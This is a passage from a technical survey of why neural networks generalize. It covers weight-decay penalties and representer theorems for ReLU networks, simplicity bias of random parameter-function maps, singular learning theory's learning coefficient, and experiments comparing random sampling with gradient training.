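The integral is the total change of slope, counting increases and decreases alike. The other term accounts for the neuron strength needed to produce an overall tilt. For example, the line f(x) = x never bends, but the network has to build it as [x]₊ − [−x]₊, which takes two neurons of strength 1. The formula gives |1 + 1| = 2.

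To compare the two rules, suppose a network has to fit the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so the slope of any fit must change by at least 2 in total. The table shows four exact fits.

| Fit | Value at 1.5 | Value at 4 | Total change of slope | ∫f″² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, 2[x − 1.5]₊ | 0 | 5 | 2 | infinite |
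| Straight segments, [x − 1]₊ + [x − 2]₊ | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | infinite |
| Parabola from 1 to 2, straight elsewhere | 0.25 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The l2 rule selects the cubic spline, which needs neurons with kinks throughout the interval from 0 to 3. It rules out the first two fits because concentrating weight on a single neuron makes the integral of γ² infinite. Under weight decay on both layers, the first three fits are equally good and the spline is worse, so the optimal fit can use a single neuron or infinitely many.

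This tie is possible because the slope only increases, and its total change is the same whether it increases suddenly or gradually. If the data are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the slope has to fall from 1 to −1, and only the two straight segments do this with a total change of 2. The cubic spline through those points has a total change of 3.

Savarese and colleagues saw such a tie when they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on the same ten points with a small amount of weight decay. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they computed different functions. The penalty narrowed the choice of function, but the final one must also have depended on another part of the set-up, such as the width or the starting weights.

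### How many neurons a solution needs

*Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) extends the theory to any number of inputs. It proves that, for N training examples with d inputs each, a network with at most N − d − 1 ReLU neurons plus an unpenalized linear function of the inputs can reach the lowest penalized loss. For the four points above, the limit is two neurons.

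This resembles the limit on nonzero coefficients in a smallest-l1 description, but the proof is harder with a continuum of atoms. A neuron's kink can lie arbitrarily far away, so it is not obvious that a minimizer exists. Parhi and Nowak proved that one does, and *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform* (Unser, 2022) later clarified their analysis and described the full set of solutions.

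Such results, which express the solution of a problem about functions using finitely many building blocks, are called representer theorems. The classical one covers l2-type penalties in kernel methods, where the solution is unique and the labels affect only the weights on the kernel functions. With the l1-type penalty, the solution may not be unique, and the labels also help determine which neurons it uses.

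Once a network is wide enough to reach the limit, adding neurons cannot lower the penalized loss further, and the old solutions remain optimal. More width then adds redundancy without changing which functions have the smallest penalty. For classification into two classes, Parhi and Nowak also bound the gap between training and test loss. If the penalty is at most B, the inputs have bounded length, and the network has no extra linear function, the main term of the bound is proportional to B/√N, regardless of the number of neurons. The bound is informative only if some function with a modest penalty fits the labels.

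Ordinary weight decay gives this l1-type penalty because of how ReLUs scale. With squared ReLUs, it would instead penalize a neuron of strength s = |c|‖a‖² in proportion to s^(2/3), the same power as for weights written as a product of three factors. Parhi and Nowak recover the l1-type penalty in this case by penalizing ‖a‖⁴ instead of ‖a‖².

With several inputs, a ReLU neuron bends along a line, plane or hyperplane instead of at a point. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and colleagues, 2019) gives an expression for the smallest weight norm needed to represent a function in this case. The expression uses the Radon transform, which adds up a function over every hyperplane and so matches the shape of the neurons' folds. Total curvature over the whole space does not measure this norm. Savarese and colleagues constructed a bump for which a natural version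 of total curvature is zero, although the network needs nonzero weights. Ongie and colleagues also show that sufficiently smooth functions need only a finite weight norm, but the number of derivatives that this guarantee requires grows with the number of inputs.

### Attempts at depth

All these theorems concern a single hidden layer. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points, the learned functions still minimized the one-layer cost, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. They also studied an architecture that runs many deep networks in parallel, and derived a penalty with the power 2/L for depth L, which favours sparsity more strongly. They left the cost for ordinary deep networks open.

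*Reframing Neural Networks* (Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey, 2021) approaches depth through sparse coding. It represents the network's input using a dictionary, with the neurons' activations as coefficients. The redundancy is therefore in the different activations that can represent the same input, rather than the different weights that can compute the same function.

To describe an input x with nonnegative coefficients w, sparse coding minimizes

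½‖x − Bw‖² + λ(w₁ + … + w_k),

where the columns of B are the k atoms. A standard algorithm repeats a gradient step on the squared error, subtracts λ from each coefficient, and sets any negative ones to zero. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 1, the first round gives [Bᵀx − λ]₊, which is exactly the output of a ReLU layer with threshold λ.

The result of one round can be far from the exact solution. For the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the input (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the ReLU layer gives (0.9, 0.9, 1.314), while the exact solution is (0, 0, 1.314). Further rounds correct for the overlap between atoms, leaving only the diagonal one active. If the atoms were perpendicular unit vectors, one round would be enough.

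In their deep frame approximation framework, Murdock and colleagues choose the activations of all layers of a deep network together, so that a few active neurons in each layer approximately reconstruct the layer before it. This is a single sparse coding problem with one large frame that contains the layers' weight matrices as blocks. An ordinary forward pass approximates the solution one layer at a time.

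Depth might help by limiting how much atoms must overlap. In a fixed number of dimensions, more atoms must overlap more. The mutual coherence of k atoms in d dimensions is at least √((k/d − 1)/(k − 1)). For 100 dimensions, this bound is 0.071 with 200 atoms and 0.095 with 1,000. Adding a layer increases the dimensions of the large frame as well as the number of atoms, so the overlap need not grow. Skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, give the atoms more nonzero entries, which allows them to overlap less.

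Murdock and colleagues compare architectures using the deep frame potential, the sum of the squared inner products between atoms of the large frame. It gives a lower bound on the coherence, and its smallest possible value depends only on the architecture, so they can calculate that value without training data. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, architectures with a lower minimum tended to have lower validation error. Networks with skip connections had a lower minimum and lower validation error than networks of the same size without them.

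This correlation is weak evidence about inductive bias because architectures with different connections also differ in the functions they can compute and in how easily they train. Very deep networks without skip connections, for example, are hard to train. Low coherence can guarantee that an input has a unique sparse description, but it does not determine which weights training will find. The method also does not apply directly to transformers, because self-attention connects parts of the input in ways that depend on the data.

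The forward-pass approximation was better supported. Networks that ran more rounds of the algorithm were about as accurate as ordinary ones and more robust to adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause mistakes. But extending the one-layer results on weight decay to deep networks would require a formula for the smallest weights that can produce each function, which deep frame approximation does not provide. Even with one hidden layer, the theorems describe the global minima of the penalized loss but do not prove that gradient descent reaches them.

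## Counting the parameter settings behind each function

The preferences described so far came from small norms or the path of gradient descent, but the largest-volume rule depends on neither. Guess and check chooses each function that fits the data with probability proportional to the number of settings that compute it, as in the nine-setting example. To work out which functions this rule favors in a real network, we need to know how the network's settings are divided among functions.

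### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this division for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. With 128 possible inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion random parameter settings would almost certainly give ten billion different functions. But in the experiment's samples of up to that size, some functions appeared repeatedly.

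The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, fitted the data with no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and the thousandth most common about 0.001%. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but there were only enough samples to confirm the first ten or so.

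Every high-probability function also had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by writing each function as a string of 128 outputs and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low when a string repeats a few patterns. Probability also fell as the smallest Boolean expression for the function got larger. A convolutional network applied to 1,000 CIFAR10 images showed a similar relation between probability and another complexity measure.

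They explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The idea behind it is that anyone who knows the parameter-function map can use a code with short names for common functions. A function with probability P then needs a name of about log₂(1/P) bits. If the map itself has a short description, every probable function therefore has one too.

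The bound does not prove that a map favours any function, and simple functions can be rare without violating it. It is also uninformative for maps that need a long description. The random matrix in the experiment by Dingle and colleagues is such a map, because a description has to list the sign of every entry. Its bias was strong but unrelated to simplicity.

Changing the parameter distribution had very little effect in the seven-input experiment, but it can have a large effect in other networks. When the weights of a deep tanh network are large enough, the network becomes chaotic, and tiny differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that every function is equally likely in the fully chaotic limit.

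Between these extremes, Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, finds that larger initial weights reduce a in the bound below 1. Even a small reduction matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−aK), their total probability is about 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, every level of complexity gets a similar share, but with a = 0.9, the functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Networks in this regime generalized poorly.

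Mingard also studies a discrete network in which the rules of smallest norm and largest volume agree. Each parameter setting corresponds to a Boolean formula in disjunctive normal form, which joins AND clauses with ORs. The smallest weight norm among the settings that compute a function corresponds to the length of the function's shortest formula, and the function's probability under random weights falls exponentially with that length. Training with weight decay strengthens the preference for short formulas.

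### When a narrow network fits the labels

These experiments show a preference for simple functions but don't establish how much data a learner needs. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on that amount in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. In their setup, a narrow teacher network produces binary labels, and a wider student network learns them by guess and check. Each student weight takes one of Q values, including zero, independently and with equal probability. Let p be the probability that one random student computes exactly the teacher's function.

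The proof treats the random students as a list drawn before the training data. A student equivalent to the teacher fits every training set, so guess and check stops at or before the first such student. If each student has probability p of being equivalent to the teacher, the chance that none of the first T are is (1 − p)ᵀ, which is small once T is a few times 1/p.

Next, consider a student that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. It fits N independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). The chance that any of the first T students is both this bad and a perfect fit is therefore at most Te^(−εN). This is small once N is somewhat larger than ln(T)/ε, or roughly ln(1/p)/ε. Keeping track of the constants, Buzaglo and colleagues show that

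N > (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that p is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5.

We still have to show that p is not too small. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden neurons, the student has 1,000, and neither network uses thresholds. The student has 101,000 weights, 100,000 into the hidden layer and 1,000 out of it. It matches the teacher if five of its neurons copy the teacher's and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. The 99,500 incoming weights of those 995 neurons can have any values, so p is at least Q^(−1,500) and −ln p is at most 1,500 ln Q.

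If we instead counted every setting of the 101,000 weights separately, the corresponding figure would be 101,000 ln Q. The table shows how the bound changes with the student's width for Q = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Hidden neurons in student | All weights | Weights that must match | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,100 | 600 | 8,400 |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,500 | 20,900 |
| 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 10,500 | 145,700 |

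The standard bound based on all 101,000 weights would require about 1.4 million examples. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the idle neurons. The five useful neurons could also be anywhere in the layer, which multiplies the number of matching settings by up to 10¹⁵, but with Q = 4 this lowers the requirement only as much as removing 25 weights would.

Extra width still increases the number of weights that must take particular values, because each additional neuron must have an outgoing weight of zero. The increase is larger in deeper networks. If the student has a second hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and the teacher needs five of them, each of the five must have zero weights from the 995 idle neurons in the layer below. The number of weights that must match rises to 6,500. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving every neuron an adjustable scale helps, because setting that scale to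 zero turns off the whole neuron. With these scales and the same widths, only 2,531 parameters have to match, so the bound requires fewer examples even though the network has more parameters.

The form of the redundancy therefore matters, as Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate with a simple programming language. Each program is a string of C bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END". If we draw all C bits uniformly at random, the function computed by a program of length k, including END, has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ regardless of C, because any bits can follow END. If we instead draw uniformly from the programs that stop exactly at END, a short program is no more likely than a long one.

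The spare bits also have no effect if the learner looks for the single most probable bit string that fits. All strings of length C are equally probable, so those that fit are tied. Short programs have an advantage only when the learner samples strings or adds up the probabilities of all the strings that give the same function.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem is useful only if a suitably narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the error of real networks on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs. For the bound to match the roughly 25% error of ResNet50, a standard image network, the teacher could have only 5% of the usual number of channels in each layer, leaving about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether such a network exists. Even if one does, training a small network directly might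 not find it, because small networks are harder to optimize.

With continuous weights, an exact match has probability zero, so the proof must allow for small errors. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that no training example lies too close to a boundary where a teacher neuron switches on or the label changes. For Gaussian inputs, they found the distances to these boundaries so small that the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

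Another experiment used sampling on the factored linear models that gradient descent makes sparse. The weights had a Gaussian distribution, and the true function had a single nonzero weight. Using two or three factors per weight, which is enough for gradient descent to favor sparse solutions, barely improved on sampling the weights directly. Using many more factors helped significantly.

### Random circuits and very deep networks

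In *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Berchenko (2024) makes a similar argument for Boolean circuits, and stresses that sampling a function uniformly, as in the no-free-lunch count, differs from building one from random parts. Building a random tree of AND and OR gates does not make all functions equally likely, even if every choice in building it is uniform.

If the smallest tree that computes a function of n binary inputs has L gates, a large random tree computes the same function with probability at least about (8n)^(−L). This bound doesn't depend on the size of the random tree, much as the result above depended only weakly on the student's width. The rest of the proof again compares the number of guesses with the chance that a bad guess fits all the data.

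For a million images of 784 black-or-white pixels, the inequality in Berchenko's proof guarantees better than 90% accuracy for functions that need up to about 12,000 gates. Berchenko's estimate of 350,000 gates leaves out constants that matter at this size. With either figure, the guarantee covers a tiny part of the 2^(2⁷⁸⁴) possible functions.

Depth can create a much cruder preference for simple functions. Suppose each layer of a ReLU network without thresholds has w neurons, and the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero. A neuron outputs zero if all its incoming weights are negative, so an entire layer outputs zero with probability at least 2^(−w²), and every later layer then does too. With enough layers, this is almost certain to happen at some layer, which makes the whole network compute the zero function. A very deep, narrow network of this kind is therefore strongly biased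 towards simplicity but almost useless for guess and check. Berchenko concludes that the mechanism differs from the one in wide networks, where the output is a sum of many random contributions.

### The learning coefficient

For continuous weights, singular learning theory offers a more general way to count. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which different parameter settings can produce the same function. It measures how quickly the volume of settings with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered.

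Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from possible logarithmic factors, and the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes λ as a measure of the breadth of the low-loss region. A local version is defined using only the settings near one particular solution.

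In a model with N parameters and no redundancy, the loss rises as the square of the distance from the best setting in every direction. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with N axes, each proportional to √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(N/2) and λ = N/2. If N₀ directions have no effect on the loss, only the other N − N₀ axes shrink with ε, and λ = (N − N₀)/2. So 2λ can serve as an effective number of parameters.

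Some functions allow more freedom in the parameters than others. For example, suppose a single neuron computes u(v·x), where x is a list of 10 inputs, v is a list of 10 weights and u is an outgoing weight. All 11 parameters stay within a fixed range, and the loss is the squared distance between uv and the target weights.

If the target is not zero, the exact solutions form a curve, since we can increase u and shrink v to compensate. Moving in the other 10 directions raises the loss quadratically, so the volume shrinks as ε^(10/2) = ε⁵. If the target is the zero function, a setting is good enough when |u| times the length of v is at most √ε. For v of ordinary size, this restricts only u, to a range proportional to √ε, so the volume shrinks as ε^(1/2).

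Reducing the allowed error by a factor of 100 cuts the volume around the zero function by a factor of 10, and the volume around any other function by a factor of 10¹⁰. If we wrote the ten weights directly, without u, the volume would shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰ for every function, including zero. Zero has an advantage for the same reason as in the narrow-teacher theorem, where setting one outgoing weight to zero left all the incoming weights free to take any value.

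### Fit against volume

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a distribution over parameter settings and reweights each one by the probability it assigned to the observed data. If L is the average loss per sample, measured as a negative log-probability, a setting's weight after n samples is multiplied by e^(−nL). Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the local minimum lose most of their weight. Those within 1/n fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The total weight of the region around a solution is therefore roughly e^(−nL)n^(−λ), and the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

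nL + λ log n.

The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models, has half the number of parameters in place of λ.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a learning coefficient 20 higher. The complex solution gains 0.01n from its better fit and loses 20 log n from its smaller volume. With 5,000 samples, the gain is 50 and the loss is about 170, so the simple solution is favoured. The two terms are equal at about 20,000 samples, and above that the complex solution is favoured.

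The change is abrupt because these quantities are exponents. If we ignore the constants the formula leaves out, the simple solution is favoured by about 1,100 to 1 at 19,000 samples, and the complex one by about 57,000 to 1 at 21,000. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient stays favoured however much data there is.

The formula holds in the limit of large n. With less data, a weight may be redundant in practice even if it is not exactly redundant, so Bushnaq and colleagues measure the exponent at a chosen level of loss. In their example, a single parameter w has loss c²w² + w⁴, with c small. The exponent is 1/4 at losses well above c⁴, where the w⁴ term dominates, and 1/2 at losses well below c⁴, where the c²w² term dominates. With c = 0.1, the change happens at a loss of about 0.0001. A Bayesian learner would begin to resolve losses this small at around 10,000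 samples.

### Where the freedom comes from

Idle neurons are only one source of freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three others in trained networks, all of which depend on the data.

One kind of redundancy arises when the activations of a layer are linearly dependent. If one neuron's output is always twice another's, a neuron in the next layer can increase its weight on one and decrease its weight on the other to compensate, leaving its total input unchanged. Suppose 100 neurons produce activations that span only 60 dimensions. Each neuron in the next layer then has 40 independent directions in which its incoming weights can change without affecting its input, so a next layer of 100 neurons has 4,000 such directions.

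The second is a similar dependence in how the network's output responds to a layer. If the output responds only to the sum of two neurons, adding an amount to one and subtracting it from the other does not change the output. The third arises when several ReLUs switch on for exactly the same examples. They then behave like a linear layer on the data, so changing their outgoing weights can undo a small mixing of their incoming weights. For k such neurons, this gives k² free directions instead of the k from rescaling each neuron.

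Vivek Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* traces much of this to discarded information. If a small parameter change is orthogonal to the gradient of the network's output on every training input, it leaves all those outputs the same to first order. With N parameters and k training examples that each have a single number as output, there are at least N − k independent directions of this kind, and more if the gradients are linearly dependent.

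Such dependence is likely when two inputs produce the same activations at some layer. Their gradients are then identical for all later weights and can differ only for earlier ones. A ReLU that outputs zero also makes the gradients of its incoming weights zero. A network that discards irrelevant differences between inputs early could therefore have an especially large set of equivalent settings.

Hebbar's experiments gave little evidence that this idea predicts what training finds. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the dimension of the solution set was a poor predictor of which solution training reached. In further tests on very small datasets, larger networks were less likely to end at solutions with extra free directions, even though their behaviour on new inputs became more consistent. Hebbar suggests that larger networks have more of the ordinary solutions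 available.

As in linear models, a change in the parameters can leave the outputs on the training data unchanged but still change the function on other inputs. Parameter settings should therefore be counted as giving the same function only if their outputs agree on every input, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' definition of p.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse, who has worked with Mingard and Louis on the biases of random networks, doubts that singular learning theory explains generalization. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he argues that a learner's inductive bias depends on its parameter-function map and its initial distribution over parameters. The theory's main results hold for almost any choice of either, so he concludes that they cannot explain why neural networks do better than other models with redundant parameters.

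His example is a model with 15 parameters,

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴,

and one training example, which maps 1 to 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, so the learner would prefer the most complicated of these. The calculation does not bear this out. Each of the five terms contributes 1/2 whether its product has to be 0 or 1, so as complete functions all five have a coefficient of 5/2.

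A small change to the earlier neuron illustrates his point correctly. The changed neuron computes (s + uv)·x, where s is a fixed list of ten arbitrary numbers. It has the same parameters and can compute the same functions as before, but the exponent is now 1/2 near s·x and 5 near every other function, including zero. So if we can choose the parameter-function map, we can give any function a low learning coefficient.

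Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, questioned the polynomial example in the comments but accepted that models like this exist. He said the learning coefficient measures complexity relative to a model. It describes how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within that model, whereas description length is a property of the function itself.

Murfet also separated two puzzles. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, and he thinks the theory comes close to solving it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people care about, and here he agreed with Skalse that the theory has no answer yet. He argued that it does make the second puzzle more precise. For a Bayesian learner, the expected loss on new data is approximately

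L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν measures how much the fit varies across the settings the learner still considers plausible. The task is then to explain why all three quantities are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted this as a real step, but expects more from studying the parameter-function map directly.

They disagree less than the title of the post suggests. Skalse called his own example pathological and said that low coefficients almost certainly correspond to simple functions in neural networks. He objects that this connection has to come from facts about the networks, such as the probabilities Valle Pérez and colleagues measured. He also points out that the theorems concern unlimited data, where classical learning theory already explains generalization.

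### Simple without being short

Even where low coefficients do favour simplicity, the favoured solutions need not have short descriptions. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet studies a learner whose parameters describe a computer program. The computer may misread each symbol of the program with some small probability, and these probabilities are also parameters. A symbol that the program never uses adds nothing to the learning coefficient, because misreading it is harmless. A used symbol ordinarily adds 1/2, but it adds less if the program still works when the computer misreads it. Of two equally long and accurate programs, learning therefore favours the one that corrects its own errors.

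Error correction can even lead a learner to prefer a longer program. Suppose that misreading any symbol spoils the output, and that the loss grows as the square of the probability of a wrong output. A program of 60 symbols then has a coefficient of 30, and one of 100 symbols has a coefficient of 50. If the longer program runs three times and outputs the majority answer, two runs have to fail before the output is wrong. The loss then grows as the fourth power of the misreading probabilities, and the coefficient falls to 25, ignoring the few symbols needed for the vote. The learner therefore prefers the 100-symbol program with voting to the 60-symbol one if both match the data equally well.

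Murfet does not know whether neural network training has such a preference. He suggests that backup heads in transformers, which take over when researchers disable another part of the network, might be an example. It is also unclear how the Bayesian learner relates to gradient training, so the result is best taken as a reason not to assume that "simple" means "short".

### Why simple functions should be good ones

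Sterkenburg and colleagues ask why a preference for simple functions should help networks generalize, assuming that networks have such a preference in some sense of "simple". Classical learning theory has theorems about simple classes of functions. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to enough data is evidence of accuracy on new data. The newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the individual function that training selects, and they know of no comparable theorem about individual functions.

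They doubt that simplicity can be defined for a single function, because it depends on the language used to describe the function, and a different encoding can make a long description short. Counting parameters does not avoid the problem. The functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, but by choosing α we can fit any labels on a suitably chosen set of points, however many there are.

The narrow-teacher theorem connects the probability of a particular function to generalization, but its proof only requires that the random student have a reasonable chance of matching the teacher, not that the teacher be simple. With the shifted neuron above, the same kind of argument would favour s·x, however arbitrary s is. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related point about PAC-Bayes bounds, which also weigh functions by a probability chosen before training. These bounds can be informative for real networks,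 but only if the functions that fit the data are probable under that choice, which is an assumption about the problem.

Pakman and colleagues criticize the volume hypothesis on similar grounds. How well a function generalizes depends on the true function and the test inputs, so whether good solutions fill most of the volume depends on more than the network and training set. They regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, which can be defined without the test data.

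Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the missing assumption. The world might be simple, but they find this too general to explain much. People might collect and label data in ways that produce simple patterns. Or the assumption might hold only in particular fields, for reasons specific to each. Skalse accepts that an assumption of this kind is necessary and says mathematics cannot establish it.

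When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a seven-input network on target functions of different complexity, its error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and it generalized poorly on random functions.

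## Random sampling compared with gradient training

Counting parameter settings predicts what guess and check would find, but people train networks by gradient descent. If the volume hypothesis is right, the difference hardly matters, because almost any method that finds a fit would probably find one that generalizes well. Researchers have tested this by comparing sampled and trained networks of the same kinds.

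### A million trained networks

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares random sampling with gradient training function by function. The researchers used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, which learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ different functions could fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from random starts, stopping each run once the network labelled every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

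Guess and check would take far too long with 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers get wider. A million draws from this distribution, conditioned on the training data, had an average test error of 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for the trained networks. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 99.96% of the draws and 97.70% of the trained networks. How often a function appeared among the draws and among the trained networks typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although functions that fit the training data had an average probability of only 10⁻³⁰.

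They found similar agreement for convolutional networks, a network that classified film reviews, and several optimizers. The details of training had smaller effects. With the Adam optimizer, for example, using 512 images per step instead of 32 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that the methods agree because the functions' volumes differ by so many orders of magnitude. Gradient descent probably also reaches a function with an enormous volume from many starting points. When the differences in volume are smaller, the training path should matter more. They saw this after randomizing 20% of the training labels, when the average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks, so most training runs ended at functions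 that the sampling never produced.

The Gaussian process is an imperfect substitute for guess and check. It assumes infinitely wide layers, and in the main comparison it had to match target outputs of 1 and −1, whereas guess and check accepts any network whose outputs have the right sign, however small. A version of the Gaussian process that required only the right sign also agreed well with training, though less closely, and it relied on a further approximation.

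### Weakening the preference for simple functions

Agreement between the methods does not show that volume causes good generalization, so *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* changed the volumes. It compared ten-layer tanh networks that took seven binary inputs and had initial weights with a standard deviation of 1 or 8. The larger weights push the networks towards the chaotic regime, where most random draws give complex functions. Even with a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

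The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. On simple targets, the networks with larger initial weights made many more errors on the other 64. On very complex targets, both versions did poorly.

The researchers predicted the complexity of the trained functions by multiplying a prior by a likelihood. The prior is the share of random networks at each level of complexity. The likelihood is the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples, about (1 − ε)ᵐ, as in the narrow-teacher proof. Suppose many functions are each wrong on 5% of inputs and together have 100 times the volume of the true function. After 64 examples, about 3.8% of that volume still fits, which is nearly four times the volume of the true function. After 100 examples, only 0.6% still fits, which is less than the volume of the true function.

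The calculation averaged the likelihood over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity and used no information about gradient descent. Its predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs, for both weight scales and for different targets and amounts of data.

In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity hardly changed the error of the networks with small initial weights, but it steadily increased the error of a learner that chose uniformly among the functions that fit the data. The ability to express complex functions therefore did little harm when simple functions had larger volumes.

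Larger initial weights also raised the test error on MNIST and CIFAR10. But changing the initial weights alters both the training path and the volumes, so either could have caused the higher error. The successful predictions for the seven-input networks are better evidence for the role of volume.

### Guess and check on a few images

Earlier work had cast doubt on the importance of the optimizer. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. With every method, the network generalized far better than a linear model.

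In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested guess and check. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network labelled every training image correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Test accuracy was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. Other weights for the same network can fit those training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images.

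The comparison included only networks with similar training loss. Once a ReLU network labels every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any predicted label, so Chiang and colleagues normalized the weights before measuring the loss. They acknowledge that gradient training does much better when the losses are not matched, because guess and check mostly finds fits with a higher loss.

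Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent agreement between random sampling (guess and check) and gradient training to the starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights started between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient training and 82.8% for random sampling. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales the weights to each layer's size, gradient training reached 96.3%, while random sampling stayed about the same.

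In these networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class, so the scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check. But in gradient training, large weights produce large outputs, and the loss is then almost zero as soon as the predicted labels are right. The gradients become tiny, and training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training images.

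Peleg and Hein also used gradient descent to further train networks they had found by guess and check. Although these networks already fitted the data, the extra training improved test accuracy in almost every case. In this experiment, the fits that generalized best occupied only a small part of the volume, but gradient descent still reached them.

### Width helps one method

Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks generalized better under guess and check. Peleg and Hein found that this result depended on how Chiang and colleagues normalized the loss. They had divided the network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries). A 100 × 100 identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of 10, so three such layers would shrink the normalized output by a factor of 1,000 without making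 the function flatter.

Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input. Wider sampled networks then did worse rather than better at a fixed normalized loss. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization.

By that measure, the redundancy added by extra width improved gradient training in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. It barely changed the accuracy of guess and check or the probability that a random network fits the data.

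When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalized well. The narrow network therefore had good parameter settings, so greater expressivity does not explain the benefit of width. With only a few images, training did not find those settings.

Adding depth made guess and check less accurate, and it either lowered the accuracy of gradient training or left it about the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but only for small training sets.

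### Measuring volume with more data

Guess and check soon becomes impractical as the training set grows. Random labels match the correct labels of 32 two-class examples with a probability of about one in four billion. Methods from statistical physics can estimate the relevant volumes of parameter space without relying on random guesses to fit the data.

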